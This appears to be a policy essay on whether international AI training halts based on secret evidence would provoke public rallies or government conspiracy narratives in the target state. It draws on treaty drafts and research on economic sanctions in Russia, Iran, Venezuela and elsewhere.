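# Nationalist backlash against AI training halts imposed on undisclosed evidence

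## What is withheld, from whom, and who might resist

A training halt is an order or binding decision that a state's developers stop training AI models above some limit. No country has received such an order from abroad, but researchers have drafted treaties that would make one possible. The evidence behind it could easily be secret, such as a test result too dangerous to publish or a report from an informant. People in the affected country would then have to give up something valuable on the word of foreigners, and some of them would probably resist for that reason alone. *Backlash* is resistance that the restriction itself causes among the public, officials or developers, as distinct from opposition that already existed. A government that faces backlash, or shares in it, might reject the halt, or promise to obey and keep training in secret.

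The *sender* is the state, group of states or international body that imposes a restriction, and the *target state* is the state whose developers have to stop training. *Undisclosed evidence* is evidence for the restriction that the sender keeps from the target state's public, government or developers.

### What a halt would stop

In training, computers adjust a model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model performs well. For the most capable models, called frontier models, this takes thousands of specialised chips. Training runs are usually measured by the number of arithmetic steps they take, called floating-point operations (FLOP). Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed treaty proposals made since 2023 and found that most would regulate training above a set number of FLOP, with suggested thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵. More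 computation tends to produce a more capable model, and inspectors can count chips. It is much harder to know before training what a model will be able to do.

A treaty can impose a limit in FLOP from its first day, but a *capability trigger* starts a halt only after a finding that AI has reached a named dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others recommended "if-then commitments" of this kind in the journal *Science*. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, from the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, turned them into a treaty proposal. In Scholefield and colleagues' version, government AI safety institutes audit every model above a compute threshold. If the institutes conclude that a model poses an unacceptable risk, member states must make sure its developer pauses.

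Such a finding would rest largely on evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, and these are weak evidence even when everyone can see them. Small changes in a question's wording can shift a model's score. Scholefield and colleagues also report the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because answering biology questions is very different from helping a non-expert build a weapon. Righetti proposes tests that would persuade policymakers and the public, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could build one with AI help. Competent people could therefore dispute a capability trigger with all the results in front of them. If the sender withholds the results, nobody in the target state can even check what sort of test it ran.

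### The draft agreement of November 2025

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until people know how to do it safely. Their proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is specific enough to show how secrecy would work in practice.

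Two bodies would run the agreement. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would set policy by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under a Director-General would coordinate chip tracking and training run reviews, and either council member could veto its decisions.

Nobody could carry out a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a government would have to declare the run beforehand and open its code and data to review. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve it in writing. Either side could refuse, and the text does not require a reason. The Technical Body could also pause a run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring pointed to "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". This capability trigger is loose, since Scher and colleagues do not define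 "worrisome". In urgent cases the Director-General could change the FLOP limits for thirty days without waiting for the council to approve the change.

Washington and Beijing could therefore veto a pause aimed at their own companies. France or India could not, unless the council had admitted them.

Much of the evidence would come from national intelligence agencies. The Technical Body would have to protect state and commercial secrets, but it would also have to pass everything it held, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Most other governments, and the public in every country, would face a halt on undisclosed evidence unless an official chose to release it. The council could share sensitive information with governments it invited to its deliberations, and the Technical Body could give officials a summary of test results. The Director-General could release details to member states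 or the public if this might be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction.

A state that doubted another's conduct would notify it, and the other would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then hold closed technical sessions or approve an inspection, and the host would have to open the site to inspectors within 24 hours. If the council found a violation, it could demand extra monitoring, require the state to give up hardware, or call for sanctions. The draft does not provide for appeal to an outside court, and the council has to supply only "appropriate information" from what it holds.

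The enforcement provisions go furthest. They apply when there is "credible evidence", another undefined phrase, that any state, including one that never joined, is breaking the limits or imminently intends to. A member could then sabotage or seize that state's chips and, as a last resort, destroy them by military force. The attacker would have to publish its purpose, the activities and assets it had targeted, and the conditions on which it would stop, but not its evidence. A government could therefore bomb a data centre without having to show the public any proof that forbidden training had taken place, although the council would review the action afterwards.

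None of this is close to adoption. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) still wrote, in the version published in conference proceedings in July, that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

### Why a sender would keep its evidence secret

One reason to withhold the evidence is that it could teach others the dangerous ability. A convincing demonstration that a model can help design a pathogen is also partly a set of instructions. In a December 2026 statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that they had told the US government but were restricting access to the findings and withholding their methods. The law can also discourage disclosure. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers who study how far AI helps with weapons development,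 or who publish the results, may inadvertently violate national security laws or the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. They often test harmless stand-in tasks instead, which leaves the size of the real danger uncertain. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists some research on testing for dangerous abilities as an area of mutual interest, but warns that methods for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a system could be sensitive to share.

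The other reason is to protect intelligence sources. Scher and colleagues expect to learn of violations partly from satellites, intercepted signals, and whistleblowers inside laboratories, for whom they propose anonymous channels and asylum. They also note that intelligence services commonly forbid anyone who receives a secret from sharing it without permission from the agency that supplied it. An international body could therefore have good proof of a violation that it isn't allowed to disclose.

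These two motives call for hiding evidence from different people. If the sender fears spreading a recipe, it can still show the results, perhaps without the method, to a few trusted experts in the target government. If it fears for an informant in a state laboratory, the target government is the party it most needs to keep the evidence from, and even a shortened version might identify the informant. Evidence from espionage would therefore probably be kept more secret. When that evidence concerns the target state's own hidden training, the government already knows whether the charge is true and only its public does not, whereas a finding about what AI in general can now do may be new to both.

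Outsiders cannot easily tell either motive from an excuse. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns that an exception for hazardous findings can become "a cover for selective opacity". It proposes a named committee, including an independent reviewer, to rule on each restriction, and a public notice that the restriction exists and roughly why. This procedure is for research groups, and a rival government would hardly trust reviewers picked by the sender. The public notice would work better between governments, because a sender can publish its reasons for secrecy without revealing what it is withholding.

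### How much the target state sees, and whether it agreed

The sender can withhold evidence to different degrees. In the mildest form of secrecy, it hides the evidence from the public but shows all of it to the target government, whose ministers can have their own experts check it and, if persuaded, vouch for it at home. Under partial disclosure, the government gets a summary, or results without the methods behind them. Its experts can look for contradictions but cannot rule out error or selective quotation, and people who already opposed the halt can point to the gaps. If the government sees nothing, it can rely only on the sender's reputation and cannot honestly vouch for the halt.

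How much the public learns can also vary. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists options for outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. They could publish nothing, not even that a review took place. They could also confirm only that it took place, summarize their findings briefly, or issue a full report after the company has requested redactions. In every case, relevant staff at the company would see the private findings. The same may not be true between states, because a government that has seen the evidence may have had to promise not to show it to its own developers.

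Halts also differ in whether the target state consented. A state may have agreed in advance by signing a treaty that names the trigger and the procedure, so any later dispute is about whether the facts meet terms it accepted. Or a sender may impose the halt from outside, through trade restrictions, sanctions or force. The November 2025 draft contains both, since members consent and non-members face enforcement anyway. It also creates an awkward middle case, in which a member that accepted the treaty in general finds that the Director-General has lowered the limit overnight. A halt is *reciprocal* if it binds the sender's own developers on the same terms, which an imposed halt need not do.

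Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that states will want a way out of any such agreement because their view of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly. Finke also argues that a state left with too little sovereignty becomes more likely to violate the agreement. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, while Scher and colleagues ask for twelve months, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters. In the scenario Finke considers, no member can switch off another's chips, and the main reason to comply is that a state would damage its reputation by breaking its word. Undisclosed evidence would weaken even that incentive, because third countries that have not seen the proof can't tell a justified refusal from a broken promise and may not punish either very hard.

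### Who can resist, and how

The public does not train models, so it influences a halt through politics, above all through a possible *rally effect*, a rise in support for a government because of outside pressure on the country. The government decides whether to obey the order and strongly influences how people at home understand it. It may offer them a *foreign-conspiracy narrative*, which presents the halt as a hostile plot with a false pretext. Developers have the chips and the skilled staff. Scher and colleagues estimate that there are around 5,000 researchers at top AI companies worldwide, with perhaps a few hundred critical to frontier work, so the attitudes of a small group matter a great deal. Some of them might lobby against a halt or help to evade it, and others might report the evasion.

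The target state can comply, refuse openly, or continue in secret. If it complies, it stops training above the limit, even if grudgingly. If it refuses, it publicly rejects the halt or leaves the agreement behind it, which may be lawful. If it continues in secret, it claims to obey while it keeps training, and its chances of success depend heavily on how well outsiders can detect hidden chips.

An angry public rewards a leader who openly defies the foreigners, but secret training earns no such support because the public does not know about it. Secret training suits a government that wants the technology but fears the penalties for refusing the halt. Resentment among the officials and engineers who would have to do the work and keep quiet about it probably matters more to whether training continues in secret than street protests do.

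### What has to stand in for a real case

The closest diplomacy has come to limiting AI training is a proposed warning system, which would not itself limit training. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the two governments had agreed to keep talking and had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

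A forecast therefore has to draw on other situations. Research on economic sanctions examines how people react to outside pressure, though the reasons for the pressure are usually public. Some of this research uses survey experiments, which give randomly chosen groups different information before they answer. Past accusations against China, North Korea and Iran relied on secret intelligence, but they concerned weapons rather than a technology with so many civilian uses. Reactions to AI restrictions and slowdown proposals in 2025 and 2026 at least concern the right technology. For example, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports China's official response to the slowdown that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026. But this was only a proposal, made in a published essay, and China could reject it without disobeying anyone.

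## Estimating whether the public will rally behind its government

In economic sanctions, as in a halt, foreigners take something away from a country to change what it does. Researchers still disagree about whether sanctions weaken or strengthen the targeted government, and much of the argument goes back to the sanctions on Rhodesia.

In November 1965 Ian Smith's government declared Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, independent of Britain in order to keep power with the white minority. Britain and other countries responded with sanctions. The Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung used the case in *On the Effects of International Economic Sanctions* (1967) to attack what he called the naive theory of sanctions, which held that people tolerate the resulting shortages and unemployment only up to some limit. Past it, the leaders split from each other or from the public, and the government has to give in.

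Galtung argued that hardship can pull a society together at first. People who go without for the same cause feel more solidarity, which makes them willing to give up more. They also get used to each new shortage, so their tolerance keeps rising. Meanwhile the government has time to find substitutes, reorganise the economy and smuggle in what the country can't make. Political collapse may come much later than those imposing the sanctions expect, or never.

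Galtung expected sanctions to rally people behind their government only if they saw the sanctions as an attack on the whole group, not just part of it. They also had to dislike the sender or feel little attachment to it, believe in their own goals, and see no better alternative. White Rhodesians met these conditions and the black majority did not, so the solidarity he described was among the people Smith's government depended on. White rule lasted until the end of the 1970s, when guerrilla war, sanctions and diplomatic pressure together pushed the government into negotiations. In a 2026 review essay comparing sanctions from 1949 to 2023, Schneider suggests that Galtung was pessimistic partly because sanctions had so little success during the Cold War.

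In *Economic sanctions*, Galtung (2006) concluded from conversations during the Yugoslav wars that UN sanctions had unified Serbia's population, though this was one observer's impression and he offered no survey to support it. Even the democratic opposition, which strongly opposed Slobodan Milošević's government, agreed with it that the sanctions were unjust and rested on the mistaken belief that Belgrade was behind everything Serbs did. Something similar could easily happen after an AI training halt imposed on undisclosed evidence, because people who can't stand their own government may still agree with it that the foreigners have got the facts wrong.

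On the other side, a statistical study by Marinov (2005), *Do Economic Sanctions Destabilize Country Leaders?*, followed many countries over time and found that economic pressure destabilises the leaders it targets. Marinov also argued that sanctions can't work without doing this, presumably because a leader who feels safe in office has little reason to concede. But senders may target leaders who are already in trouble. Licht (2015) accounted for the risks leaders already faced and used better data on how they lost power. Licht found a much smaller effect and concluded that sanctions rarely destabilise their targets.

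A forecaster can learn fairly little about public opinion from whether a leader survives sanctions, and needs surveys to find out what people think. A leader can fall because the generals desert him while most people still support him, or survive because hardly anyone noticed the sanctions.

### Frye's experiments in Russia

The United States and the European Union imposed sanctions on Russia in 2014, after it annexed Crimea from Ukraine. President Putin's approval ratings stayed very high while the economy struggled, and critics of sanctions cited this as a prime example of a rally. The political scientist Timothy Frye tested the idea with two survey experiments in *Do Economic Sanctions Cause a Rally around the Flag?* (2017). He knew of no other survey experiments on sanctions in a non-democracy.

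The first survey took place in November 2016, just after the US presidential election, with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Russians. Interviewers asked people to rate their support for the Russian leadership from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). Some respondents got only this question. Others first heard that the United States had imposed sanctions on Russia since 2014, and a third group heard the same about the European Union. If sanctions cause a rally, these reminders should have raised support. Frye repeated the survey in January 2017 with 1,600 people and added a reminder that gave the annexation of Crimea as the reason for the sanctions.

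| What respondents heard first | Average support, November 2016 | Average support, January 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.52 | 3.59 |
| The US has levied sanctions | 3.40 | 3.71 |
| The EU has levied sanctions | 3.46 | – |
| The US levied sanctions in response to the annexation of Crimea | – | 3.95 |

In November, support was slightly lower with each reminder, though Frye found no discernible effect. In January, support was 0.12 points higher with the US reminder. If the reminder had no effect, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 24% of the time, so Frye did not count it as a rally. The result isn't strong evidence against a rally either, because the figures are compatible with anything from a slight fall to a rise of about 0.3 points. But in November, support was 0.12 points lower with the US reminder, which makes a large effect unlikely.

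Mentioning Crimea, however, led to a rise of 0.36 points over the group that heard nothing. (Frye calls this 36 percentage points, but it is about a third of one step on a five-step scale.) Both this difference and the difference from the group that heard only about the sanctions were statistically significant. Frye thinks Russians were rallying behind the annexation, which was extremely popular, and that the sanctions had little to do with it. He warns that simply comparing approval ratings with and without sanctions is likely to mislead, because the acts that bring on sanctions, such as seizing territory or developing nuclear weapons, are often popular at home.

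The sanctions did more harm to the sender's reputation. In November, average support for the United States was 2.10 on a scale from 1 to 5, and 1.92 among people who had heard about US sanctions. January's results were similar. But the damage may not last. In January, one group heard that many experts expected Donald Trump to weaken the sanctions, and it rated the United States 0.31 points higher than people who had heard nothing.

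### If people do not know the reason

Frye's result is hard to apply to a halt on undisclosed evidence. If people react mainly to the reason for a restriction, then how they react when they can't see the reason matters a great deal. On a quick reading, they would react little, since Russians who heard about sanctions without a reason barely changed their views.

This reading is doubtful because respondents probably already knew the reason. Sanctions had been in the news for more than two years, so anyone who heard the short reminder could have thought of Crimea on their own. The longer version may just have made them more likely to think of it. Nobody in the experiment had to make sense of a restriction whose cause was secret. Frye also reports no group that heard about Crimea but not sanctions, so it's unclear whether people were reacting to the annexation itself or to the idea of foreigners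 punishing Russia for it. Testing the effect of secrecy would require telling everyone about the same new restriction but only some people what the evidence is.

The reason for a halt could also be very different from the annexation of Crimea. If the sender has found that a new kind of model can help a novice make a pathogen, some people would probably accept the halt if they could see the evidence. Keeping it secret loses their support. But the evidence might instead be an informant's report that the country's own laboratory has secretly pulled ahead of everyone else. Publishing that might make people proud of the laboratory and angrier about the halt, much as Crimea did. Secrecy could therefore make a rally more likely in the pathogen case and less likely in the other. In either case, people will soon start guessing at the reason, and their government will be keen to suggest one.

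### Where outside pressure seems to have helped the government

Frye suspected that the sanctions on Russia caused no rally partly because they fell on particular firms and individuals and cost ordinary people little. Ordinary Ukrainians did face higher costs when Russia cut its gas exports to Ukraine during a dispute and the price of gas rose sharply. *Sanctions and Public Opinion* (Seitz and Zazzaro, 2019) examined Ukrainians' political and economic views before and after the dispute. It compared people connected to a centralised gas or heating system, who felt the price rise most directly, with people who were not. Those with a connection were more likely to move towards favouring Western-style political and economic systems, which the Ukrainian government also preferred.

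This is a better test of hardship than a reminder in a survey, because the whole country lived through the same news but only some people faced the full price rise. It is less clear that the response was a rally behind the government, since someone who has just paid more because of dependence on Russian gas has a practical reason to favor closer ties with the West, whatever they think of the government.

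Even a narrow measure that causes little hardship can provoke a backlash, though. In 2015 the European Union decided to label goods produced in the West Bank, which probably cost most Israelis very little. Grossman, Manekin and Margalit (2018), in *How Sanctions Affect Public Opinion in Target Countries*, found that the decision increased Israelis' hostility towards Europe and their support for hardline policies. In a survey experiment that varied the type of sanction and the sender, people were likely to support concessions only if a country they regarded as a key strategic ally imposed a comprehensive boycott, which Grossman and colleagues consider very unlikely.

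Iran is probably a closer parallel to a halt, because the sanctions on it were largely a response to its nuclear programme. In 2018 the Trump administration withdrew from the 2015 agreement limiting this programme and reimposed heavy sanctions, a policy it called "maximum pressure". *Who rallies round the flag?* (Rezaeedaryakenari, Ghafouri and Kasap, 2025) examines how more than 1,000 Iranian influencers responded to this policy, using nearly two million of their tweets. It estimates each influencer's attitude to the government with supervised machine learning, in which a program learns from examples that people have labelled and then classifies the rest.

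Comprehensive sanctions, which hit the whole economy, generally made the influencers warmer towards the government, including its moderate opponents. Targeted sanctions, which single out particular people or organisations, had a milder effect that depended on the target. When the United States sanctioned Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, reformists moved towards the government, but people who wanted to overthrow it moved further away. When it listed the Revolutionary Guards as a terrorist organisation, conservatives rallied but reformists did not.

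This may have affected street protests. Babak RezaeeDaryakenari, who led the study, argues in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Paradox of Economic Sanctions Against Non-Democratic Regimes* that protests over economic hardship after 2018 failed largely because of brutal repression, but also because activists and politicians who might have backed them were inclined to rally round the flag. In a doctoral dissertation, Liou likewise found that information about sanctions reduced sympathy for antigovernment protests. People who heard competing accounts from the sanctioning country and their own government also tended to oppose human rights values, and seeing the sanctioning country as a threat was a key factor. If a halt worked the same way, people might come to distrust AI safety itself because a hostile country had used it to justify the halt.

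Farzanegan and Gholipour (2026), in *Economic Sanctions and Nationalist Solidarity*, studied ordinary Iranians over a longer period by comparing the World Values Survey's 2005 sample of 2,667 people with its 2020 sample of 1,499. The share who were very proud of their nationality rose from 62.8% to 83.5%, and the share who put strong defence forces first among national aims rose from 12.6% to 35.4%. The share with a great deal of confidence in the armed forces rose from 21.4% to 70.2%, but the share with that much confidence in the government rose only from 16.9% to 18.9%, and in parliament from 12.5% to 19.9%. Differences between the samples in age, income, religiosity and other characteristics explained little of these changes.

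If this was a rally, it was behind the country and its army much more than behind its politicians. If a government responded to a halt by handing AI development to the military, the move might be popular. But two surveys fifteen years apart can't show what caused the change, and Farzanegan and Gholipour call their results associations. Iran was already under US sanctions in 2005. In January 2020, two or three months before the second survey, the United States killed Qasem Soleimani, a senior commander in the Revolutionary Guards. Farzanegan and Gholipour also mention that in Russia the share of people who were very proud was 44.2% both before and after the 2014 sanctions, so sanctions don't have this effect everywhere.

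### Venezuela and unpopular policies

Mikkel Sejersen points out that Russians liked the annexation of Crimea and the Israeli public shared its government's position on West Bank settlements, so in both cases the countries imposing sanctions were attacking a popular policy. For *Severing the lifelines of tyranny* (2019), Sejersen ran an experiment in Venezuela, where the sanctions were a response to the repression of protesters and much of the public did not side with the government. Each respondent received one of four descriptions of sanctions, chosen at random.

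In Sejersen's experiment, published as *Winning Hearts and Minds with Economic Sanctions?* (2020), people were more likely to support sanctions on members of Nicolás Maduro's government than on the country as a whole, and the reason for the sanctions also mattered to them. The effect was strongest among moderates, smaller among opposition supporters, and absent or even negative among government supporters. Sejersen concludes that targeted sanctions are less likely to cause a rally, particularly when the public cares about the reason for them.

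That conclusion goes beyond the data. The experiment measured support for the sanctions, and someone can object to sanctions without supporting the government more. Venezuela was also a fairly favorable case for the sender. Of the 21 governments in Sejersen's list of targeted sanctions since 2000, only those of Iran and North Korea faced them mainly over nuclear weapons, and both were also under strong comprehensive sanctions. The others had used repression, fought civil wars, seized power or got into similar conflicts, in which part of the population might well side with the sender. A halt has no obvious allies of this kind, unless people already fear AI or resent the companies that build it. Venezuelans could also judge the reason for the sanctions from what they had seen themselves, while moderates can't judge a halt based on evidence they haven't been shown.

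### Weaknesses in the methods

Reminding people of two-year-old sanctions is a poor proxy for announcing new ones. By 2016 most Russians had presumably formed an opinion of the sanctions. An early rally could have faded by then, or it could have lasted and already been included in Frye's baseline of 3.52. A training halt would be news, so the first reaction could be much stronger than the reaction to a reminder.

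Respondents may also hide what they think, especially in authoritarian countries. An experiment like Frye's can still make a fair comparison between groups, because all of them have much the same reasons to be careful. Comparisons over time are less reliable, because a government that becomes more frightening may look as if it has become more popular. Fear could explain some of the enthusiasm for Iran's army, although people who were simply afraid would presumably have praised the government and parliament as well. Influencers have their own reasons for caution in public posts, and they aren't a representative sample of the population.

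Support for a government can appear to rise even when nobody has changed their mind. *Why Economic Sanctions Backfire* (Idrobo, 2024) argues that sanctions on Venezuela disproportionately hurt the government's opponents and led them to emigrate. A poll of those who stayed would then find a higher share supporting the government.

The hardest problem is that sanctions often coincide with a war. *How has the war in Ukraine affected Russian sentiments?* (Elinder, Erixson and Hammar, 2024) reports that support for Putin rose by 13 percentage points within weeks of the February 2022 invasion in polls by the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, and by 25 points between 2021 and 2022 in Gallup's annual polls. Attitudes to the West worsened. Fear of answering honestly probably doesn't explain the whole increase, since answers to less sensitive questions, such as how optimistic people felt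 about the future, moved in a similar direction. But severe Western sanctions followed the invasion within days, and the polls can't separate the effects of the two. Support for Putin had also risen by 29 points with the annexation of Crimea, and by 24 points with the 2008 war in Georgia, when the West imposed no comparable sanctions. A war therefore seems able to raise support without sanctions.

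Recent Iranian polling has the same problem. The Center for International and Security Studies at Maryland, or CISSM (2026), surveyed Iranians in autumn 2025, a few months after the Twelve-Day War with Israel and the United States. It found notable signs of a rally, including very positive views of some government and military actions during the war. CISSM's *Iranian Public Opinion Soon After the Twelve-Day War* also reports political and economic discontent. By January 2026, the government was carrying out a deadly crackdown on nationwide protests, according to Iran International's *Tehran talks tough on Washington but tests diplomatic off-ramps* (2026).

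### When to expect a rally

If a halt comes without any military threat, stops a few companies from training and leaves existing AI services running, a forecaster should start by expecting little change in support for the government and a noticeable fall in opinion of the sender. Most people's daily lives would stay the same, at least at first, so they would experience little of the shared hardship that Galtung thought brought people together. The secrecy of the evidence makes this estimate less certain, but none of these experiments tested its effect, so it isn't a good reason to change the estimate much.

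A rally becomes more likely if people think the halt is aimed at the country as a whole. The sender has some control over this, since it can name the companies and say what they may still do. But people may take even a narrow halt as a national insult if they treat frontier AI as a national project, as many Israelis apparently did with a labeling rule. Public attitudes toward the work before the halt also matter. If people are proud of their AI companies, the case is more like Crimea. If many already fear AI, moderates may tolerate a halt, as they tolerated targeted sanctions in Venezuela.

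Who imposes the halt also matters, and a disliked rival acting alone is probably the worst choice. The Israeli respondents would consider concessions only for a close ally. Schneider finds support for Galtung's view that coercion by multilateral organisations is more effective than coercion by a single country, but this finding is about whether sanctions work and only indirectly about public opinion. A reciprocal halt should cause less resentment than a one-sided one, but this is a guess.

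People also listen to their own country's politicians. *International sanctions and domestic backlash* (2025), a study of EU sanctions over the rule of law in Hungary and Poland, argues that framing and endorsements by political actors can both affect how citizens see sanctions. An opposition leader who hasn't seen the evidence for a halt has little basis for endorsing it. The sender could show the evidence in confidence to the leaders of several parties, and some of them might then vouch for the halt. If even the government's critics say the charge looks false, as in Serbia, a rally is more likely and will probably include more of the public.

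The use of force would change the forecast most. The big jumps in Putin's support all came with military action, and the draft agreement of November 2025 would let members destroy a state's chips by military force without publishing their evidence. After such an attack, a forecaster should expect a substantial rally almost regardless of the other conditions, though the Iranian protests of January 2026 suggest the rally might not last long.

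## Estimating what the government will make of the restriction

Most people would learn about a halt from their own government, or from news reports of what it said. If they can't see the evidence, they will have few other explanations to compare with the official one at first. Ministers could present the halt as a sensible precaution, or as an attack from which only they can protect the country. Governments under sanctions often present the sanctions in the second way.

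### Turning pressure into a claim to rule

A government that blames a foreign conspiracy needs an enemy, preferably one that people already distrust. It calls the stated reason for the restriction a pretext and alleges a hidden motive, much as Beijing did when it called Amodei's slowdown plan a Cold War script. For a halt, the obvious motive to allege is that the sender wants to keep its own AI companies ahead. The government then blames the enemy for any hardship, including hardship that its own mistakes caused, and treats people at home who see some sense in the restriction as the enemy's helpers.

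The political scientist Scott Radnitz (2022) explains in *Why Democracy Fuels Conspiracy Theories* that people with little in common may feel they share a fate once a leader tells them of a plot against them all. The leader can then pose as a fellow victim and as their defender, however rich or powerful he is, and can attack his critics instead of answering them. Turkey's government called the Gezi Park protests of 2013, which began over building plans in Istanbul, an American and Zionist plot. Iran's government claimed that the United States had trained and paid the people who protested against fuel prices in 2019 and early 2020. Georgia's ruling party accuses the West of trying to drag the country into a war with Russia, and CRRC Georgia (2025) reports that the party often blames a "Global War Party" controlled by a hidden elite.

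Sanctions suit such stories because the outside pressure is real, so the government only has to make up the motive. *Sanctions can be counter-productive in instigating democratic reform in authoritarian regimes* (2015), by Julia Grauvogel and Christian von Soest of the German Institute of Global and Area Studies, gives examples. In Zimbabwe, ministers and party officials asked the European Union to keep them on its sanctions list because they feared looking like sell-outs if it removed them. Uzbekistan's government accused the main opposition party of sacrificing the national interest for Western support. A training halt could have similar effects. The head of an AI company might rather be named in the order than be the only developer the foreigners had spared.

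Narrow measures don't prevent this. According to von Soest (2023), in *How Authoritarian Regimes Counter International Sanctions Pressure*, governments portray even sanctions on particular people and firms as an imperialist attack on the whole country. A sender that names three companies in its restriction can't control whether news coverage in the target country mentions them.

### A comparison of 120 sanctions episodes

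*Claims to legitimacy count* (Grauvogel and von Soest, 2014) examines when sanctions strengthen the governments they target by comparing 120 episodes from 1990 to 2011 in which the United Nations, the United States or the European Union sanctioned an authoritarian government.

They used qualitative comparative analysis, a method for finding combinations of conditions that go with an outcome. An ordinary statistical model usually estimates how much each factor adds on average, which can mislead when a factor matters only if others are present, as a match matters only near fuel. Qualitative comparative analysis instead checks whether cases with the same combination of conditions also have the same outcome.

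In the "fuzzy set" version that Grauvogel and von Soest chose, every case has a score from 0 to 1 on each condition. A government that scores 0.9 for strong claims to legitimacy and 0.6 for having few links to the sender scores 0.6 for the combination, because the lowest score counts. If nearly every government scores at least as high on the outcome as on the combination, the researchers treat the combination as sufficient for the outcome.

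A claim to legitimacy is a government's public argument for its right to rule, such as an ideology or its part in a war of liberation. Grauvogel and von Soest considered these claims along with repression, economic vulnerability, the target's ties to the country imposing sanctions, and whether the sanctions were comprehensive. Their working paper, *Claims to Legitimacy Matter* (2013), found that a rally occurred most often when comprehensive sanctions hit a government with strong claims and few links to the country imposing them. Their summary of the result in the 2014 article mentions only the strong claims and the few links, so the breadth of the sanctions is probably the least certain part of the combination. Links matter because it is easier to demonise a country that few people trade with or visit.

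Cuba, Eritrea and North Korea fit the pattern well. Sanctions had a very different effect in South Africa, where they encouraged resistance to apartheid, and in Burundi, where they helped bring about peace negotiations. Grauvogel later examined this opposite reaction across 75 sanctions episodes in sub-Saharan Africa, in work the Willy Brandt School of Public Policy describes as a study of mobilisation against the regime.

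Grauvogel and von Soest wrote in January 2015 that Western sanctions were clearly helping President Putin, even though Russia traded extensively with the European Union and the sanctions were targeted. Frye's experiments later found no clear rally around the government. In a 2023 review, von Soest agreed with Frye about Crimea and concluded that outside pressure alone rarely causes a rally.

The measurements have weaknesses too. Grauvogel and von Soest got their legitimacy scores from a survey of experts, because honest opinion polls are hard to conduct under repressive governments. The experts rated what governments claimed, not what people believed. They may also have rated some claims as strong partly because the government making them had lasted so long, which would make the claims seem to explain more than they do.

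The bigger problem for a forecast about a halt is that Grauvogel and von Soest studied whether authoritarian rule persisted, and a government can become more secure and still give the sender what it wants. In addition, the largest category of sanctions, according to von Soest, aims to promote democracy and human rights, and rulers resist demands that might remove them from power. He finds that authoritarian governments are more likely to accept limited, clearly defined demands, such as a halt above a stated number of FLOP. If the evidence is secret, though, the government may not know what would persuade the sender to lift the halt, and could come to see a limited demand as unlimited.

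The type of government also matters. In von Soest's review, governments built around one leader are more likely to make concessions and to collapse, while established party regimes such as China's withstand pressure better. Democracies concede more often than either, because voters can remove a government that lets the economy suffer. Von Soest also notes that pressure from influential groups usually matters more than what the general population wants. The owners of chips and data centres would be such a group, and unusually, their interests would favour defying the sender, at least until sanctions cost them more than the halt did.

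### When governments allege a plot, and whether it pays

Radnitz and his assistants collected more than 1,500 conspiracy claims from the media of 12 post-Soviet countries, covering 1995 to 2014. In *Revealing schemes* (2021), he reports that the most repressive governments, such as those of Turkmenistan and Belarus, rarely made such claims and preferred to use the media they controlled to praise themselves. Claims were more common in Ukraine, Georgia and Kyrgyzstan, where leaders had to win elections and their rivals could attack them in the press. Radnitz told UW News (2021) that conspiracy theories "come in handy to rulers whose power is in some doubt".

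This seems to contradict von Soest, who finds that authoritarian governments regularly turn sanctions into propaganda, but they partly count different things. A government can denounce sanctions as imperialist without alleging a secret plot, since the sanctions, and usually the reasons for them, are public. That is harder when the evidence is secret, because a government that calls it false more or less has to claim that somebody secretly made it up.

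A halt is also the kind of event that prompts conspiracy claims. Radnitz found that rulers tend to see conspiracies in mass protests, terrorist attacks and challenges to sovereignty. Russian officials mostly avoided conspiracy claims in the 1990s and in Putin's first years, even when NATO invited former Soviet allies to join. That changed in 2004 and 2005, after events that appeared to threaten Russia's sovereignty and its status as a great power. The claims began as a defensive response and became a steady policy. A government with no history of making such claims might therefore still make them about a halt.

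It is less clear that these claims win support. Radnitz tested them with a survey experiment in Georgia and Kazakhstan, described in *Dilemmas of Distrust* (2022). Respondents read about a suspicious event that might have been a conspiracy. Radnitz randomly varied who was involved and how officials interpreted the event. The official interpretation had little effect on whether respondents saw a conspiracy. Their geopolitical loyalties mattered much more, so they were more likely to suspect one when the story matched their existing view of the countries involved.

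The setup is a useful comparison for a halt on undisclosed evidence because respondents had to interpret an ambiguous event they couldn't investigate. But they read about it only once, whereas a real government could repeat its version of events every night for months, and people would also hear it from friends.

Radnitz argues that repeated claims of foreign plots can hurt the government making them. People may stop believing it when the disasters it predicts never arrive, or wonder what it did to make so many enemies. Cynical people may also conclude that a leader who always talks about plots is probably involved in some. In *Can Russia "Export" Its Conspiracy Theories?*, he reports that people in the region who didn't trust their government were more likely to believe conspiracy theories, including geopolitical ones. Someone might therefore agree that a halt was a foreign plot and still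 think no better of the ministers who said so.

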